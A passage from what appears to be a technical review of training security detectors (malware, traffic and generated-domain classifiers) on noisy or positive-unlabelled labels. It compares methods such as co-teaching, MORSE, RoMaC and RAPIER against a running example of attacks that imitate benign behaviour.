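With cross-entropy, the effects of the benign and malicious labels balance, so the prediction stays at 0.019. With the other two losses, the benign labels have more effect and the prediction falls. MAE takes it to 0, the same value as for benign records elsewhere, so the prediction no longer reflects the small excess of malicious labels in the shared region. With generalised cross-entropy, it settles at about two in a million. In theory, this still ranks the shared region above the other benign-looking records, but a real network is unlikely to learn differences that small.

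Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a truncated version that excludes a record from training while its u is below a threshold, which they set at 0.5. It would exclude all 30 correctly labelled mimics, whose u is 0.019.

*Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness* (2023) states that the theory behind conventional robust losses assumes that label errors don't depend on the record. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem for varying noise is a partial exception, but it doesn't cover attacks that imitate benign behaviour. Researchers are still designing robust losses. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) converts ordinary losses into ones with MAE's constant-sum property. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) notes that networks may still fit the wrong labels late in training.

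### Early-learning regularisation

Networks tend to learn common patterns first and memorise exceptions later. Early-learning regularisation, which Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses this by discouraging a network from abandoning its early predictions. For each record it keeps t, a running average of the network's past probabilities of "malicious". With g as the current probability, it adds this term to the cross-entropy:

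λ log(1 − a), where a = gt + (1 − g)(1 − t)

The quantity a measures agreement between the network's current and past predictions. As a approaches 1, the term becomes strongly negative, so consistent predictions lower the loss. The constant λ scales this term.

This helps prevent the network from memorising a stray false alarm, but it also hinders learning from a correctly labelled mimic. Suppose the network's early predictions give a mimic an average probability of 0.02 of being malicious. If the network later raised that to 0.9, the cross-entropy would fall by about 3.8. With λ = 3, the added term would rise by about 9.3, so the total loss would increase and training would discourage the change.

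### Noise transition matrices

For the whole running example, a single noise transition matrix, or table of error rates, would be:

| True label | Observed benign | Observed malicious |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benign | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Malicious | 0.305 | 0.695 |

Forward correction builds this matrix into the loss:

1. The network outputs g, its estimate of the probability that a record is truly malicious.
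2. The training code uses the matrix to convert g into the probability of a malicious label, 0.01(1 − g) + 0.695g.
3. Cross-entropy compares that probability with the observed label.
4. After training, the detector uses g and ignores the matrix.

This is the noise equation with constant error rates. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) proves that the corrected loss on noisy labels has the same minimiser as the original loss on clean labels, if the transition matrix is correct and invertible. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) notes that the procedure avoids the numerical problems of inverting the matrix.

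No single matrix is correct for the running example. A matrix based on the exact average error rate gives every attack a 30.5% chance of a benign label, but the chance is 5% for overt attacks and 90% for mimics. A network that matches the observed rate of 0.019 in the shared region will fit g ≈ 0.013, which implies 39 malicious records there instead of 300. For overt attacks, the observed rate of 95% is higher than the matrix allows, so the network fits g = 1, which happens to be correct. The corrected network therefore implies about 739 attacks in the dataset instead of 1,000.

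Zhang and Sabuncu describe a further problem, which arises even when the matrix is correct. If each true label is more likely to be observed correctly than not, a network large enough to memorise its training data can minimise the corrected loss by predicting each record's observed label with certainty. Those predictions also minimise ordinary cross-entropy, so the correction helps only to the extent that something prevents the network from memorising.

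The developer usually has to estimate the matrix too. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes one approach, which is to train an uncorrected network first and estimate the matrix from its predictions. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks, one trained on all the data and the other on a growing set of records that are probably labelled correctly. At first, a record joins this set if the first network's prediction matches its label. Later, both networks' predictions must match the label. The method then calculates the matrix using the second network's predictions in place of the true labels.

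If both networks detect only overt attacks, the 270 mislabelled mimics would join that set and the 30 correctly labelled ones wouldn't. The estimated matrix would give attacks a 5% chance of a benign label, which would not reflect the mislabelling of mimics. Nguyen and colleagues warn of a version of this danger, in which "hard-but-clean" and "easy-but-noisy" records can lead a model to reinforce its own mistakes, and they postpone relabelling until training has settled. Their method reduced label errors by about 25% on average in image and text datasets labelled by automated tools, but postponing relabelling would not make a mimic look less benign.

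Other methods let the matrix vary from record to record, but noisy labels alone can't determine it, as the example of two worlds showed.

### Small-loss selection and Co-teaching

Another family of methods trains only on records whose labels seem reliable. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, treat a small loss as the sign of a reliable label. Their method works like this:

1. Start two networks with the same design but different random parameters.
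2. Take a small batch of records and calculate each network's loss on every one.
3. Have each network select the records on which its loss is smallest.
4. Update each network using only the records that the other selected.
5. Repeat with new batches, reducing the share selected as training goes on.

In pass T through the data, the share selected is

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the estimated share of wrong labels. The networks therefore use nearly everything at first and drop a share τ from the tenth pass onwards, before they have had time to memorise the wrong labels. Exchanging selections is meant to stop a network from reinforcing its own errors, since two networks with different starting points should make different mistakes.

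Han and colleagues tested co-teaching on standard image datasets with artificial label errors. On handwritten digits with half of the labels flipped at random, it reached 91.32% accuracy, compared with 66.05% for an ordinary network. In a harder test, 45% of each digit's labels were changed to one particular other digit. Co-teaching reached 87.63%, while forward correction with an estimated matrix scored 0.24%, far worse than guessing. Forward correction did best, at 98.80%, with only 20% of the labels flipped at random.

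Han and colleagues' reasoning assumes that wrong labels are "evenly spread across the whole space of examples". In the running example they aren't. Take the network from the discussion of confident learning, which gives overt attacks a 0.95 probability of being malicious and every other record 0.013. Its cross-entropy losses are:

| Group | Observed label | Records | Label correct? | Loss |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
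| Mimics | Malicious | 30 | Yes | 4.35 |
| Benign | Malicious | 90 | No | 4.35 |
| Overt attacks | Benign | 35 | No | 3.00 |
| Overt attacks | Malicious | 665 | Yes | 0.05 |
| Mimics | Benign | 270 | No | 0.01 |
| Benign | Benign | 8,910 | Yes | 0.01 |

The mislabelled mimics have the smallest loss in the dataset, and the correctly labelled ones have the largest. Suppose the developer knows that exactly 395 labels are wrong and drops the 395 records with the largest loss. The 155 with the largest loss include all 30 correctly labelled mimics. The other 240 are correctly labelled overt attacks, which have the next-largest loss. The network then trains on 425 records labelled malicious instead of 785, and all 270 mislabelled mimics remain in the training set.

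Better features would change this result but not solve the problem. A network that separated mimics from benign records would still give the mimics only a 0.10 probability of being malicious, so their correct labels would have a loss of 2.3 and their wrong ones 0.11. Dropping 395 records would remove all 30 correctly labelled mimics and 240 of the mislabelled ones, leaving 30 mimics in the training data, all labelled benign.

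The second network doesn't help here, because both learn from the same labels.

### Eight methods on real malware

Most evidence for these methods comes from image data. *From Grim Reality to Practical Solution* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested eight of them on malware. The task was to assign each file to a malware family or the benign class, which is harder than separating malicious files from benign ones.

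Wu and colleagues used a Windows dataset of 500 benign files and 6,174 malicious ones from 11 families. At least three analysts with five or more years' experience had examined each malicious file, so the original labels were unusually trustworthy. To create realistic errors, the researchers looked up each file on VirusTotal and, if any vendors gave a different label, replaced the original with one of those at random. This made 13.88% of the training labels wrong.

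The Android dataset had 4,683 benign apps and 16,706 malicious ones from 12 families. The noisy labels came from one vendor, Ikarus, and the "clean" labels came from a majority vote across all vendors. The two sets of labels differed for 47.50% of the training apps.

Error rates varied enormously between families:

| Dataset | Class | Training records | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Windows | Benign | 400 | 0% |
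| Windows | WannaCry | 820 | 0.2% |
| Windows | Cerber | 944 | 15.6% |
| Windows | Ramnit | 224 | 29.5% |
| Windows | Locky | 57 | 54.4% |
| Windows | Gamarue | 508 | 75.0% |
| Android | Benign | 4,583 | 69.9% |
| Android | Smserg | 2,587 | 4.0% |
| Android | Shedun | 10,767 | 54.8% |
| Android | Dnotua | 36 | 58.3% |
| Android | Hiddad | 85 | 0% |

Wu and colleagues chose two methods from each of four categories, tuned them and ran each six times. They compared them with a plain network trained on the noisy labels. The test set had 100 files per class, so the average accuracy gives every class equal weight. The table also gives accuracy on the smallest class in each dataset:

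| Method | Main idea | Windows average | Locky | Android average | Dnotua |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain network | Ordinary training | 93.08% | 44.33% | 73.00% | 2.67% |
| Co-teaching+ | Later version of Co-teaching | 87.39% | 2.00% | 72.73% | 0.00% |
| MentorMix | Blends doubtful records with more reliable ones | 92.34% | 41.17% | 75.52% | 3.75% |
| Bootstrap | Mixes the label with the network's prediction | 92.92% | 46.33% | 72.24% | 0.33% |
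| LRT | Tests whether to trust the label or the prediction | 92.52% | 42.50% | 72.07% | 2.50% |
| Noise-adaption | Learns a transition matrix inside the network | 92.65% | 40.83% | 74.73% | 5.50% |
| LIO | Estimates a transition matrix from noisy labels | 92.30% | 38.00% | 72.56% | 3.00% |
| GCE | Generalised cross-entropy | 92.15% | 36.33% | 72.67% | 5.00% |
| ELR | Early-learning regularisation | 91.84% | 34.50% | 70.99% | 0.00% |

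On the Windows data, the plain network had the highest average accuracy. There was little room for improvement, since the same network trained on correct labels reached only 95.01%. On the Android data, where correct labels would have given 80.04%, MentorMix and Noise-adaption improved average accuracy by 2.5 and 1.7 percentage points. LIO raised the average F1 score but not accuracy. So the paper's claim that existing methods could not outperform ordinary training is too strong for the Android data. On the smallest classes, a few methods scored slightly higher than the plain network, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

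Wu and colleagues blame the combination of rare classes and high noise. Locky had 57 training files, and only about 26 were still labelled Locky after the label errors. A method that mistakenly discards a few of those has little left to learn from.

To test this explanation, they built four datasets from BODMAS, a public malware collection. They took ten malware families, cut five to a twentieth or a hundredth of their size, and flipped 30% or 60% of all labels at random. At 30%, MentorMix and Noise-adaption still raised accuracy by about two points. At 60%, no method improved it significantly, and some lowered it sharply. With the most extreme imbalance, generalised cross-entropy reached 47.15% accuracy, compared with 65.57% for the plain network, and recognised none of the test files from the rare families.

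The experiment supports the explanation, but it doesn't test imitation. The flips were random, so disguised files were no more likely to have wrong labels than obvious ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that malware writers' disguises explain why error rates differ between families in the real datasets, but they didn't measure whether the disguised files were the mislabelled ones. The published error rates also don't separate malware labelled benign, which is the error attackers aim for when they imitate benign behaviour, from malware assigned to the wrong family.

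The majority vote behind the Android labels could also be wrong. If Ikarus recognised a disguised app that most vendors missed, the app would be labelled benign and Ikarus's correct label would count as an error. About 3,200 training apps in the benign class had a malware label from Ikarus. Some may have been false alarms and others real malware. A vote among vendors can't determine which, so a method's score on this dataset measures how well it predicts the majority's verdict.

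### MORSE

Wu and colleagues' own method, MORSE, stops using suspect labels but keeps the records:

1. Train a network on all the data for a few passes.
2. In each class, keep the labels of the 15% of records with the smallest loss. Treat all other records as unlabelled, and repeat this choice at every pass.
3. Make a slightly altered copy of each unlabelled record by replacing about 10% of its feature values with values from other records. If the network assigns the copy to a class with a probability above 0.95, use that class as a provisional label.
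4. Make a second copy with about 20% of the values replaced, and train the network to give it the provisional label.
5. Later in training, give records from rare classes more weight.

Each record in a class with n usable records gets the weight (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ), with β = 0.999. A record in a class of 10 therefore gets more than 60 times the weight of one in a class of 1,000.

MORSE improved on the plain network in both datasets, especially on the smallest classes. Much of the gain came from the class weights, which have nothing to do with label errors:

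| Training method | Windows average | Locky | Android average | Dnotua |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain network | 93.08% | 44.33% | 73.00% | 2.67% |
| Plain network with class weights | 93.82% | 55.67% | 77.32% | 20.83% |
| MORSE without class weights | 92.50% | 36.50% | 74.58% | 5.17% |
| MORSE | 94.15% | 65.33% | 79.76% | 27.67% |

Adding class weights to the plain network produced about two-thirds of MORSE's average gain on each dataset. When Wu and colleagues added them to the other eight methods on the Windows data, Co-teaching+ rose from 87.39% to 93.79% and generalised cross-entropy from 92.15% to 93.89%. The best of the eight was then within 0.3 points of MORSE and barely ahead of the weighted plain network. Class imbalance seems to have been a larger problem than label noise on this dataset.

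MORSE did better with heavy random noise. With 60% of labels flipped and the most extreme imbalance, it scored 72.05%, compared with 65.57% for the plain network and 66.84% for the same network with class weights. On a two-class version of DREBIN with 45% of labels flipped at random, MORSE scored 86.60%, the plain network 84.41% and Differential Training 78.68%. Differential Training was therefore worse than leaving the labels uncorrected at that noise level.

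Class weights help with Locky because it has its own label. In a dataset with only malicious and benign labels, mimics have no label of their own, so the extra weight goes to every malicious label, and most of those belong to overt attacks. Weighting multiplies the odds of a malicious label by the same factor in every region, so it doesn't change how a well-fitted network ranks the regions. In the running example, the shared region would still rank below a region with fewer attacks and no mimicry.

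The rest of MORSE has the same difficulty as Co-teaching. It would keep the "malicious" label on 118 records, all overt attacks. It would remove the labels from the 30 correctly labelled mimics, the network would give each a 0.987 probability of being benign, and MORSE would then provisionally label them benign.

### RoMaC

*When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance*, from September 2026, builds on MORSE with a method called RoMaC. It addresses the provisional labels given to records from rare families, which are often wrong even when the network assigns them with very high confidence, because the network has learned mostly from common families. In a check on CIFAR-100, 73.8% of the confident provisional labels for records from rare classes were wrong.

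RoMaC changes three parts of the procedure. It judges each label by a running average of its loss, which is steadier than the loss at a single point in training, and removes only the 10% of labels with the highest averages. It gives provisional labels on rare families a tenth of the weight of those on common ones. It also trains six networks with different strengths of class weighting, from none to very strong, and averages their predictions.

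The test data consisted of 11,455 Android malware samples from 74 families, and the largest family had 119 times as many samples as the smallest. The original labels came from AVClass, which extracts a family name from antivirus verdicts and requires at least two engines to agree. To create errors, the researchers obfuscated 30% to 70% of the apps by encrypting text, disguising calls between functions or renaming classes. They estimated from earlier studies that this made 20% to 50% of the labels wrong.

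With half of the apps' text encrypted, the macro F1, which gives every family equal weight, was 0.503 for a plain network, 0.516 for MentorMix, 0.607 for MORSE and 0.671 for RoMaC. RoMaC also beat the others in the remaining comparisons, but its gains didn't depend on the added noise. It raised the macro F1 by 0.136 on data without obfuscation, from 0.658 to 0.794, and by 0.086 at 70% obfuscation. Much of the improvement must therefore come from handling rare families better or from combining six networks.

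The study also confirms that it is easy to discard too many labels. With 40% of the apps obfuscated, removing a tenth of the labels gave a macro F1 of 0.698, while removing half gave 0.433. Beyond a certain point, the method removed more and more correct labels.

This noise is closer to mimicry than random flips are, because obfuscation hides evidence from the engines that supply the labels. But most of the experiments used features based on sequences of low-level instructions, chosen because they withstand common forms of obfuscation. An app that fooled the engines could therefore still resemble the rest of its family in the training data, which made its wrong label stand out. A mimic, by contrast, also looks benign in the features the detector uses. The dataset also contained no benign apps, so the study couldn't test whether RoMaC would recover malware labelled benign.

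### When to use these methods

A plain network with class weights is the first method to try. It takes little compute and accounted for much of MORSE's improvement. Any more elaborate method should have to beat it on the developer's own data.

The other methods are worth testing if most labels are correct for every kind of attack the detector has to catch. In the running example, they should cope well with the 35 overt attacks labelled benign, because hundreds of similar records are labelled correctly. They can also help if the labeller was fooled by something that doesn't affect the detector's features, as in the obfuscation tests.

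A developer needs stronger evidence to use a transition matrix. If investigators have measured the error rates separately for the shared region and the rest of the data, the developer can use a different matrix for each.

Developers who use any method that selects records should log which ones it drops and exempt every record whose label an investigator has confirmed. Otherwise, the first records dropped will include a few correctly labelled attacks that imitate benign behaviour and took investigators much work to identify.

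A more robust detector can also score higher without catching more mimics. Suppose one detector catches 90% of the overt attacks in the running example and none of the 300 mimics, and a more robust one catches every overt attack but still no mimics. Recall rises from 63% to 70%, an increase about as large as MORSE's gain in accuracy on the Android data. Recall on confirmed mimics would show that neither detector catches them, but neither Wu and colleagues nor the RoMaC study reports this measure.

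## Treating benign labels as unknown

In many security datasets, a benign label only means that nobody flagged the record. Positive-unlabelled learning keeps the malicious ("positive") labels and treats every other record as unlabelled, which creates a pool that mixes benign records with undetected attacks. This method doesn't assume that unflagged records are benign, but it does require an assumption about which attacks get flagged, and the usual one fails when attackers imitate benign behaviour.

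Most of these methods also require every malicious label to be correct, so suppose investigators have identified the running example's 90 false alarms and removed their malicious labels. That leaves 695 labelled attacks (665 overt attacks and 30 mimics) and a pool of 9,305 unlabelled records, 305 of which are attacks.

### Dividing by the labelling rate

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that the labelled attacks are a random sample of all attacks, so every attack has the same chance c of getting a label. A record then has a malicious label only if it is malicious and the labeller caught it:

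p̃(x) = c × p(x), so p(x) = p̃(x) / c

This is the noise equation with no false alarms and the same miss rate, 1 − c, for every attack. The correction takes three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to tell labelled records from unlabelled ones, and make sure that its outputs are accurate probabilities.
2. Estimate c as the classifier's average output on labelled attacks that it did not train on.
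3. Divide every output by c.

The second step works if attacks and benign records do not overlap. Every labelled attack then lies where p(x) = 1, and the share of records labelled there is c. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, Elkan and Noto labelled a fifth of the positives and estimated c as 0.1928 from only 20 labelled points. As with other random label noise, a developer who only wants to rank records can skip the correction.

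In the running example, 695 of 1,000 attacks have labels, so c is 0.695 overall. But it is 0.95 for overt attacks and 0.10 for mimics:

| Group | Labelled rate | Divided by 0.695 | Divided by the group's own rate | True rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overt attacks | 0.95 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared region | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Dividing by the overall rate gives an estimate of 43 attacks in the shared region, when there are 300. It also gives overt attacks an impossible probability of 1.37. Elkan and Noto point out that no labelled rate can exceed c under their assumption, so a probability above 1 is evidence against that assumption.

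But a developer would rarely see such a clear warning, because c is unknown. The second step would estimate c as 0.909, because almost all the labelled attacks are overt. Overt attacks would then get a probability of about 1.04, which looks like an ordinary estimation error. The developer would conclude that the dataset contained 764 attacks, 33 of them in the shared region.

### Estimating the loss on benign records

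Another approach builds the correction into training. Let π be the share of all records that are malicious, and define four average losses:

- R₁ is the loss on attacks when the correct answer is "malicious".
- R₀ is the loss on benign records when the correct answer is "benign".
- A₀ is the loss on attacks if we treat them as benign.
- U₀ is the loss on all records if we treat every one as benign.

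The detector should minimise πR₁ + (1 − π)R₀. Without benign labels we can't measure R₀, but we can work it out. The whole population is a mixture of attacks and benign records, so U₀ = πA₀ + (1 − π)R₀. Rearranging this and substituting gives

risk = πR₁ + (U₀ − πA₀)

Every term now uses either labelled attacks or the whole population. On average, this estimate equals the true risk if π is correct and the labelled attacks are a random sample of all attacks.

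Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, found that a flexible model, such as a large network, can memorise the labelled attacks and become extremely confident that they are malicious, which makes A₀ very large. The bracket then becomes negative, although the loss it estimates can't be. Their version replaces the bracket with max(0, U₀ − πA₀). If the bracket falls too low on a batch of records, training takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorisation.

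They tested this on handwritten digits with 100 labelled positives, 59,900 unlabelled images and a network with far more parameters than there were labelled examples. The original estimate gave worse test results than ordinary training on 100 positives and 50 negatives. The non-negative version had the lowest test risk of the three.

Calculating U₀ requires a sample of the whole population, but in most security datasets the labelled attacks were taken out of the same pool, so attacks are underrepresented among the unlabelled records. In the running example, attacks make up 10% of all records but only 3.3% of the unlabelled ones. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that this biases the usual estimates, and corrects the bias by putting the labelled records back into the pool when calculating U₀.

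Even with this correction and the right π, mimicry distorts the estimate. A detector that flags every overt attack and nothing else misses 30 of the 695 labelled attacks, so with a loss of 1 per mistake, πR₁ is 0.0043. It flags 7% of all records and 95.7% of labelled attacks, so the bracket is 0.07 − 0.0957, or about −0.026, which the non-negative version raises to 0. The estimated error is therefore 0.43%, or 43 mistakes in 10,000 records, but the detector actually makes 300, one for each mimic.

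The bracket is negative here because mimics are under-represented among the labelled attacks, and more data would not fix that. If it stays negative on records the network did not train on, the developer should check whether π is too high or the labelled attacks are unrepresentative before attributing this to memorisation.

### Estimating how common attacks are

Kiryo and colleagues assume that π is known, but in security it usually isn't. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) explain in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that few attack labels could mean that attacks are rare or that many were missed, as in the earlier two-worlds example. Methods choose between these explanations by adding an assumption, such as that some part of the feature space contains only attacks.

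(TED)ⁿ, a method that Garg and colleagues published in 2021, uses a version of that assumption:

1. Train a classifier to tell labelled attacks from unlabelled records.
2. Find a score above which nearly all records seem to be attacks. Divide the share of unlabelled records above that score by the share of held-out labelled attacks above it. The result estimates the share of attacks in the unlabelled pool.
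3. Remove that share of the pool, starting with the highest-scoring records.
4. Train again with the rest of the pool as benign examples, and repeat until the training error settles.

In the running example, a high score would identify the overt attacks, which make up 35 of the 9,305 unlabelled records and 665 of the 695 labelled ones. The method would estimate that the unlabelled records contain about 37 attacks. It would remove the 35 overt attacks and two other records, so at least 268 of the 270 unlabelled mimics would stay in the training data as benign examples.

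### Tests on malware and generated domains

Elkind's *Where we're going, we don't need (negative) labels*, a paper from the 2024 CAMLIS conference on machine learning in security, compares (TED)ⁿ with ordinary training that treats unlabelled records as benign. One task was to recognise internet domains that malware generates automatically to contact its operators, using a dataset of 832,271 generated domains and 603,387 popular legitimate ones. The other was to recognise malware in EMBER, which has 300,000 malicious, 300,000 benign and 300,000 unlabelled Windows files for training.

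To simulate missed attacks, Elkind moved between 5% and 55% of the malicious records into the unlabelled pool, in steps of five percentage points. In a further experiment, he pooled EMBER's benign files with its real unlabelled ones. He used four measures of error. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the true label. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the trimmed version ignores the most extreme 5% of losses. The table counts the tests in which (TED)ⁿ was significantly better:

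| Experiment | Brier score | Error rate | Cross-entropy | Trimmed cross-entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Generated domains, 11 levels | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| EMBER, 11 levels | 8 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| EMBER with real unlabelled files, one test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The method clearly helped with generated domains. On EMBER, its cross-entropy was worse at every level, which Elkind attributes to a small number of very confident mistakes. The results with real unlabelled files were mixed, with a p-value of 0.053 for the error rate. All these tests compare five training runs on overlapping data, so they probably overstate the certainty of the differences.

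Elkind attributes the gap between the tasks to (TED)ⁿ's need for a classifier good enough to find the hidden attacks. Generated domains tend to be long and random-looking, while popular sites have short, memorable names. An attacker who generated names from ordinary words would remove much of that difference. The EMBER classifier, with an AUC of 0.984, was also weaker than the model published with the dataset, which had an AUC of 0.99911.

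The simulated experiments provide little evidence about mimicry because Elkind chose the hidden attacks at random, which made the labelled attacks a random sample too. Training on the real unlabelled files avoids this problem, but the test files all had EMBER's labels. Malware that had evaded VirusTotal's engines could be labelled benign in the test set, and detecting it would then count as a false positive.

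Researchers have used positive-unlabelled learning elsewhere in security. Elkind lists earlier work on malware variants, malicious domains and intrusion detection. *Learning Robust Representations for Malicious Content Detection via Contrastive Sampling* (2025) cites applications to fraud, fake reviews and cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in web pages.

### Letting the labelling rate vary

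If labelled attacks are not a random sample of all attacks, a method can use a labelling rate that depends on each record's features, x. Bekker and colleagues call this rate the propensity score, e(x), which is the chance that a malicious record with features x is labelled malicious. In the earlier notation, it is 1 − ρ₁(x).

Their method uses e(x) to count the missing attacks. A labelled attack with a labelling rate of e stands for 1/e attacks, so the method gives it that weight. The other 1/e − 1 attacks are among the unlabelled records, where training counts them as benign. To cancel their effect, the method adds a benign copy of the labelled attack with a negative weight of 1 − 1/e.

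For mimics, e is 0.10, so each labelled mimic counts as ten attacks and takes nine records off the benign count. The 30 labelled mimics therefore count as 300 attacks and take 270 records off the 2,970 unlabelled ones in the shared region, leaving 2,700 benign. Both totals are exactly right, although the method has not identified any of the hidden mimics.

The estimate depends on the assumed rate. A rate of 0.20 gives 150 attacks, while 0.05 gives 600. The estimate also varies by chance because so few mimics have labels. If the true rate is 0.10, a labeller could easily catch anywhere from 20 to 40 of the 300 mimics, so the estimate could range from 200 to 400 even with the correct rate.

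Developers rarely know these rates, and the same ambiguity prevents a method from learning arbitrary rates from the data. In the shared region, a labelling rate of 0.10 with 10% attacks fits the data as well as a rate of 0.695 with 1.4% attacks. Bekker and colleagues propose assuming that the labelling rate depends on fewer features than the true label does. The developer can then divide the data into groups, each with a constant labelling rate, and apply a correction like Elkan and Noto's within each group.

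This is most plausible if the developer collects some features after the labelling. Suppose a new log contains an entry that 200 of the 300 mimics produce and no benign record does, and that the labeller flagged 10% of the mimics both among those 200 and among the other 100. About 20 of the 200 records then have malicious labels. If the developer assumes that all 200 are attacks, the estimated labelling rate is about 0.10. Dividing the region's 30 labelled mimics by that rate gives about 300 attacks, which includes the 100 mimics that don't produce the entry.

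Without the log, no group in the region contains only attacks. A developer who assumed otherwise would estimate a labelling rate of 0.01 and conclude that all 3,000 records were malicious. The log must also record something that did not influence the labeller. If the labeller had caught 14% of the mimics with the log entry and 2% of those without it, there would still be 30 labelled mimics, but the estimated total would fall to 214.

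When there are too many groups to treat separately, Bekker and colleagues train two models in turn, one to predict whether a record is malicious and the other to predict whether an attack gets a label. Each round uses both models to update each unlabelled record's probability of being an attack. The method shares information between similar groups but still needs features that affect only one of the two predictions.

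Other methods ask for different outside information:

- *PUe* (2026) normalises the weights. What matters then is how the labelling rates compare, for example that the labeller is 9.5 times as likely to catch an overt attack as a mimic.
- *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) adds confidence scores. With 5% of positives labelled, they raised the average AUC from 0.682 to 0.711 on a diabetes dataset and from 0.797 to 0.824 on CIFAR-10 images. If a score gave the true chance that a record with those features was malicious, it would supply the missing 10% for the shared region. A labeller whom the disguise had fooled could not provide such a score.
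- *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* avoids estimating labelling rates but makes its own assumption about how records come to be labelled.

A common assumption is that more obvious positives are more likely to be labelled. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) calls this a "probabilistic gap" mechanism. This assumption fits the difference between overt attacks and mimics, but it fails for the two regions compared earlier, where the region with more attacks had the lower labelling rate.

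If a developer can afford investigations, trusted labels for a random sample of attacks in the region would give the labelling rate directly.

### Comparing an earlier pool with a later one

Data from before the imitation began can also help. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, consider attacks that change over time while benign records stay roughly the same. They use labelled attacks from an earlier period and unlabelled records from both periods. One of their methods works like this:

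1. Use the labelled attacks and the earlier pool to estimate the chance that each earlier record is benign.
2. Weight the earlier records by those chances, so that together they represent benign behaviour.
3. Train a detector to tell this benign sample from the attacks in the later pool, using an estimate of how common attacks are in each period.

Suppose that the shared region held 30% of benign records before any mimics appeared. In the later pool, with 9,000 benign records, it should hold 2,700. It holds 3,000, so about 300 of them are probably attacks. This comparison estimates the number of mimics without needing labels for them, but it doesn't identify which records they are.

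The inference fails if benign behaviour has changed. If the region's share of benign records had risen from 30% to 33.3%, the region would hold 3,000 records with no mimics. The inference also fails if the mimics were there from the start, because they would count as normal behaviour in both periods. Hammoudeh and Lowd's basic method assumes that the labelled attacks represent the ones hidden in the earlier pool. If they don't, the first step needs one of the methods for biased labels and the outside information that method requires.

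In experiments, the approach worked well when the benign class stayed fixed. In one test on handwritten digits, the positive digits in the later data were entirely different from the labelled ones. The two-step method had an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 30.9% for the non-negative method and 1.1% for a classifier trained on true labels from the later period.

Email was harder. The training spam came from a 2005 collection and the test messages from a 2007 one, whose legitimate messages also came from a different source. The method's best error rate was 25.1%, compared with about 41% for the non-negative method and 0.6% for a classifier trained on true 2007 labels. Half of the test messages were spam, so guessing would have given a 50% error rate. The method recovered useful information, but not enough to replace new labels.

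### How RAPIER corrects labels

*Low-Quality Training Data Only?*, from the 2024 NDSS security conference, goes further and distrusts malicious labels as well as benign ones. Its system, RAPIER, detects encrypted malicious traffic by assuming that normal connections resemble one another while malicious ones are scattered. With 1,000 training records, it works as follows:

1. Represent each connection by the lengths of its first 50 packets. Train a network to compress that sequence into 32 numbers and reconstruct it. This step uses no labels, so wrong labels can't distort the features.
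2. Train a second model on the records labelled normal, to estimate how densely such records occur at each point in the feature space.
3. Take the 500 records with the highest density. Relabel as normal the 250 of them that are closest, on average, to the others.
4. Relabel as malicious the 250 remaining records that are furthest, on average, from that normal group.
5. Train seven kinds of classifier on those 500 records, and let them vote on the labels of the other 500.
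6. Generate synthetic normal and malicious records to prepare the detector for future attacks.
7. Train a detector with Co-teaching to limit the effect of the remaining errors.

The original labels matter only in the second step, where they determine which records the density model is trained on. This makes RAPIER unusually tolerant of bad labels. On one dataset, it still reached an F1 of 0.752 with 60% of labels wrong.

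The main experiments used 500 malicious and 500 normal connections for training, and ten normal connections for every malicious one in testing. One dataset, DoHBrw, contains encrypted domain-name lookups, some of which attackers used to smuggle data. A second, IDS, combines an intrusion dataset with malware traffic. The third adds DoHBrw's attacks to the IDS test data, to test the detector on attacks unlike any in its training set.

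For the headline results, the researchers flipped 45% of the labels in each class at random. A separate experiment used the more realistic errors described earlier, such as whole types of malware labelled normal:

| Dataset | RAPIER, 45% random errors | RAPIER, realistic errors, average | RAPIER, 30% random errors | Best other method, 30% random errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DoHBrw | 0.770 | 0.797 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
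| IDS | 0.776 | 0.800 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| IDS with DoHBrw attacks | 0.855 | 0.867 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

These are F1 scores. A detector that flagged every connection in these tests would score about 0.17, so RAPIER's results are good for 1,000 badly labelled records. The average improvements the paper claims, between 214.9% and 352.6%, are partly due to very weak competitors, and the last two columns give a better idea of the gain. The results with realistic errors are stronger evidence than those with random errors, because the realistic errors affected some kinds of malware and not others. But the researchers didn't choose malware that resembled normal traffic, so this is not a test of mimicry.

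RAPIER is less useful when most labels are already correct. On IDS, about 16% of labels were wrong after correction, whether 20% or 45% were wrong at the start. A dataset like the running example, with 4% errors, could easily end up with more errors than it had before.

Because of the proportions in steps 3 and 4, RAPIER always relabels a quarter of the records as malicious. In the running example, it would label 2,500 of the 10,000 records malicious when only 1,000 are attacks, so at least 1,500 benign records would get the wrong label. A developer therefore has to balance the data first, but can only do so by using the unreliable labels.

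### When attacks are dense or look normal

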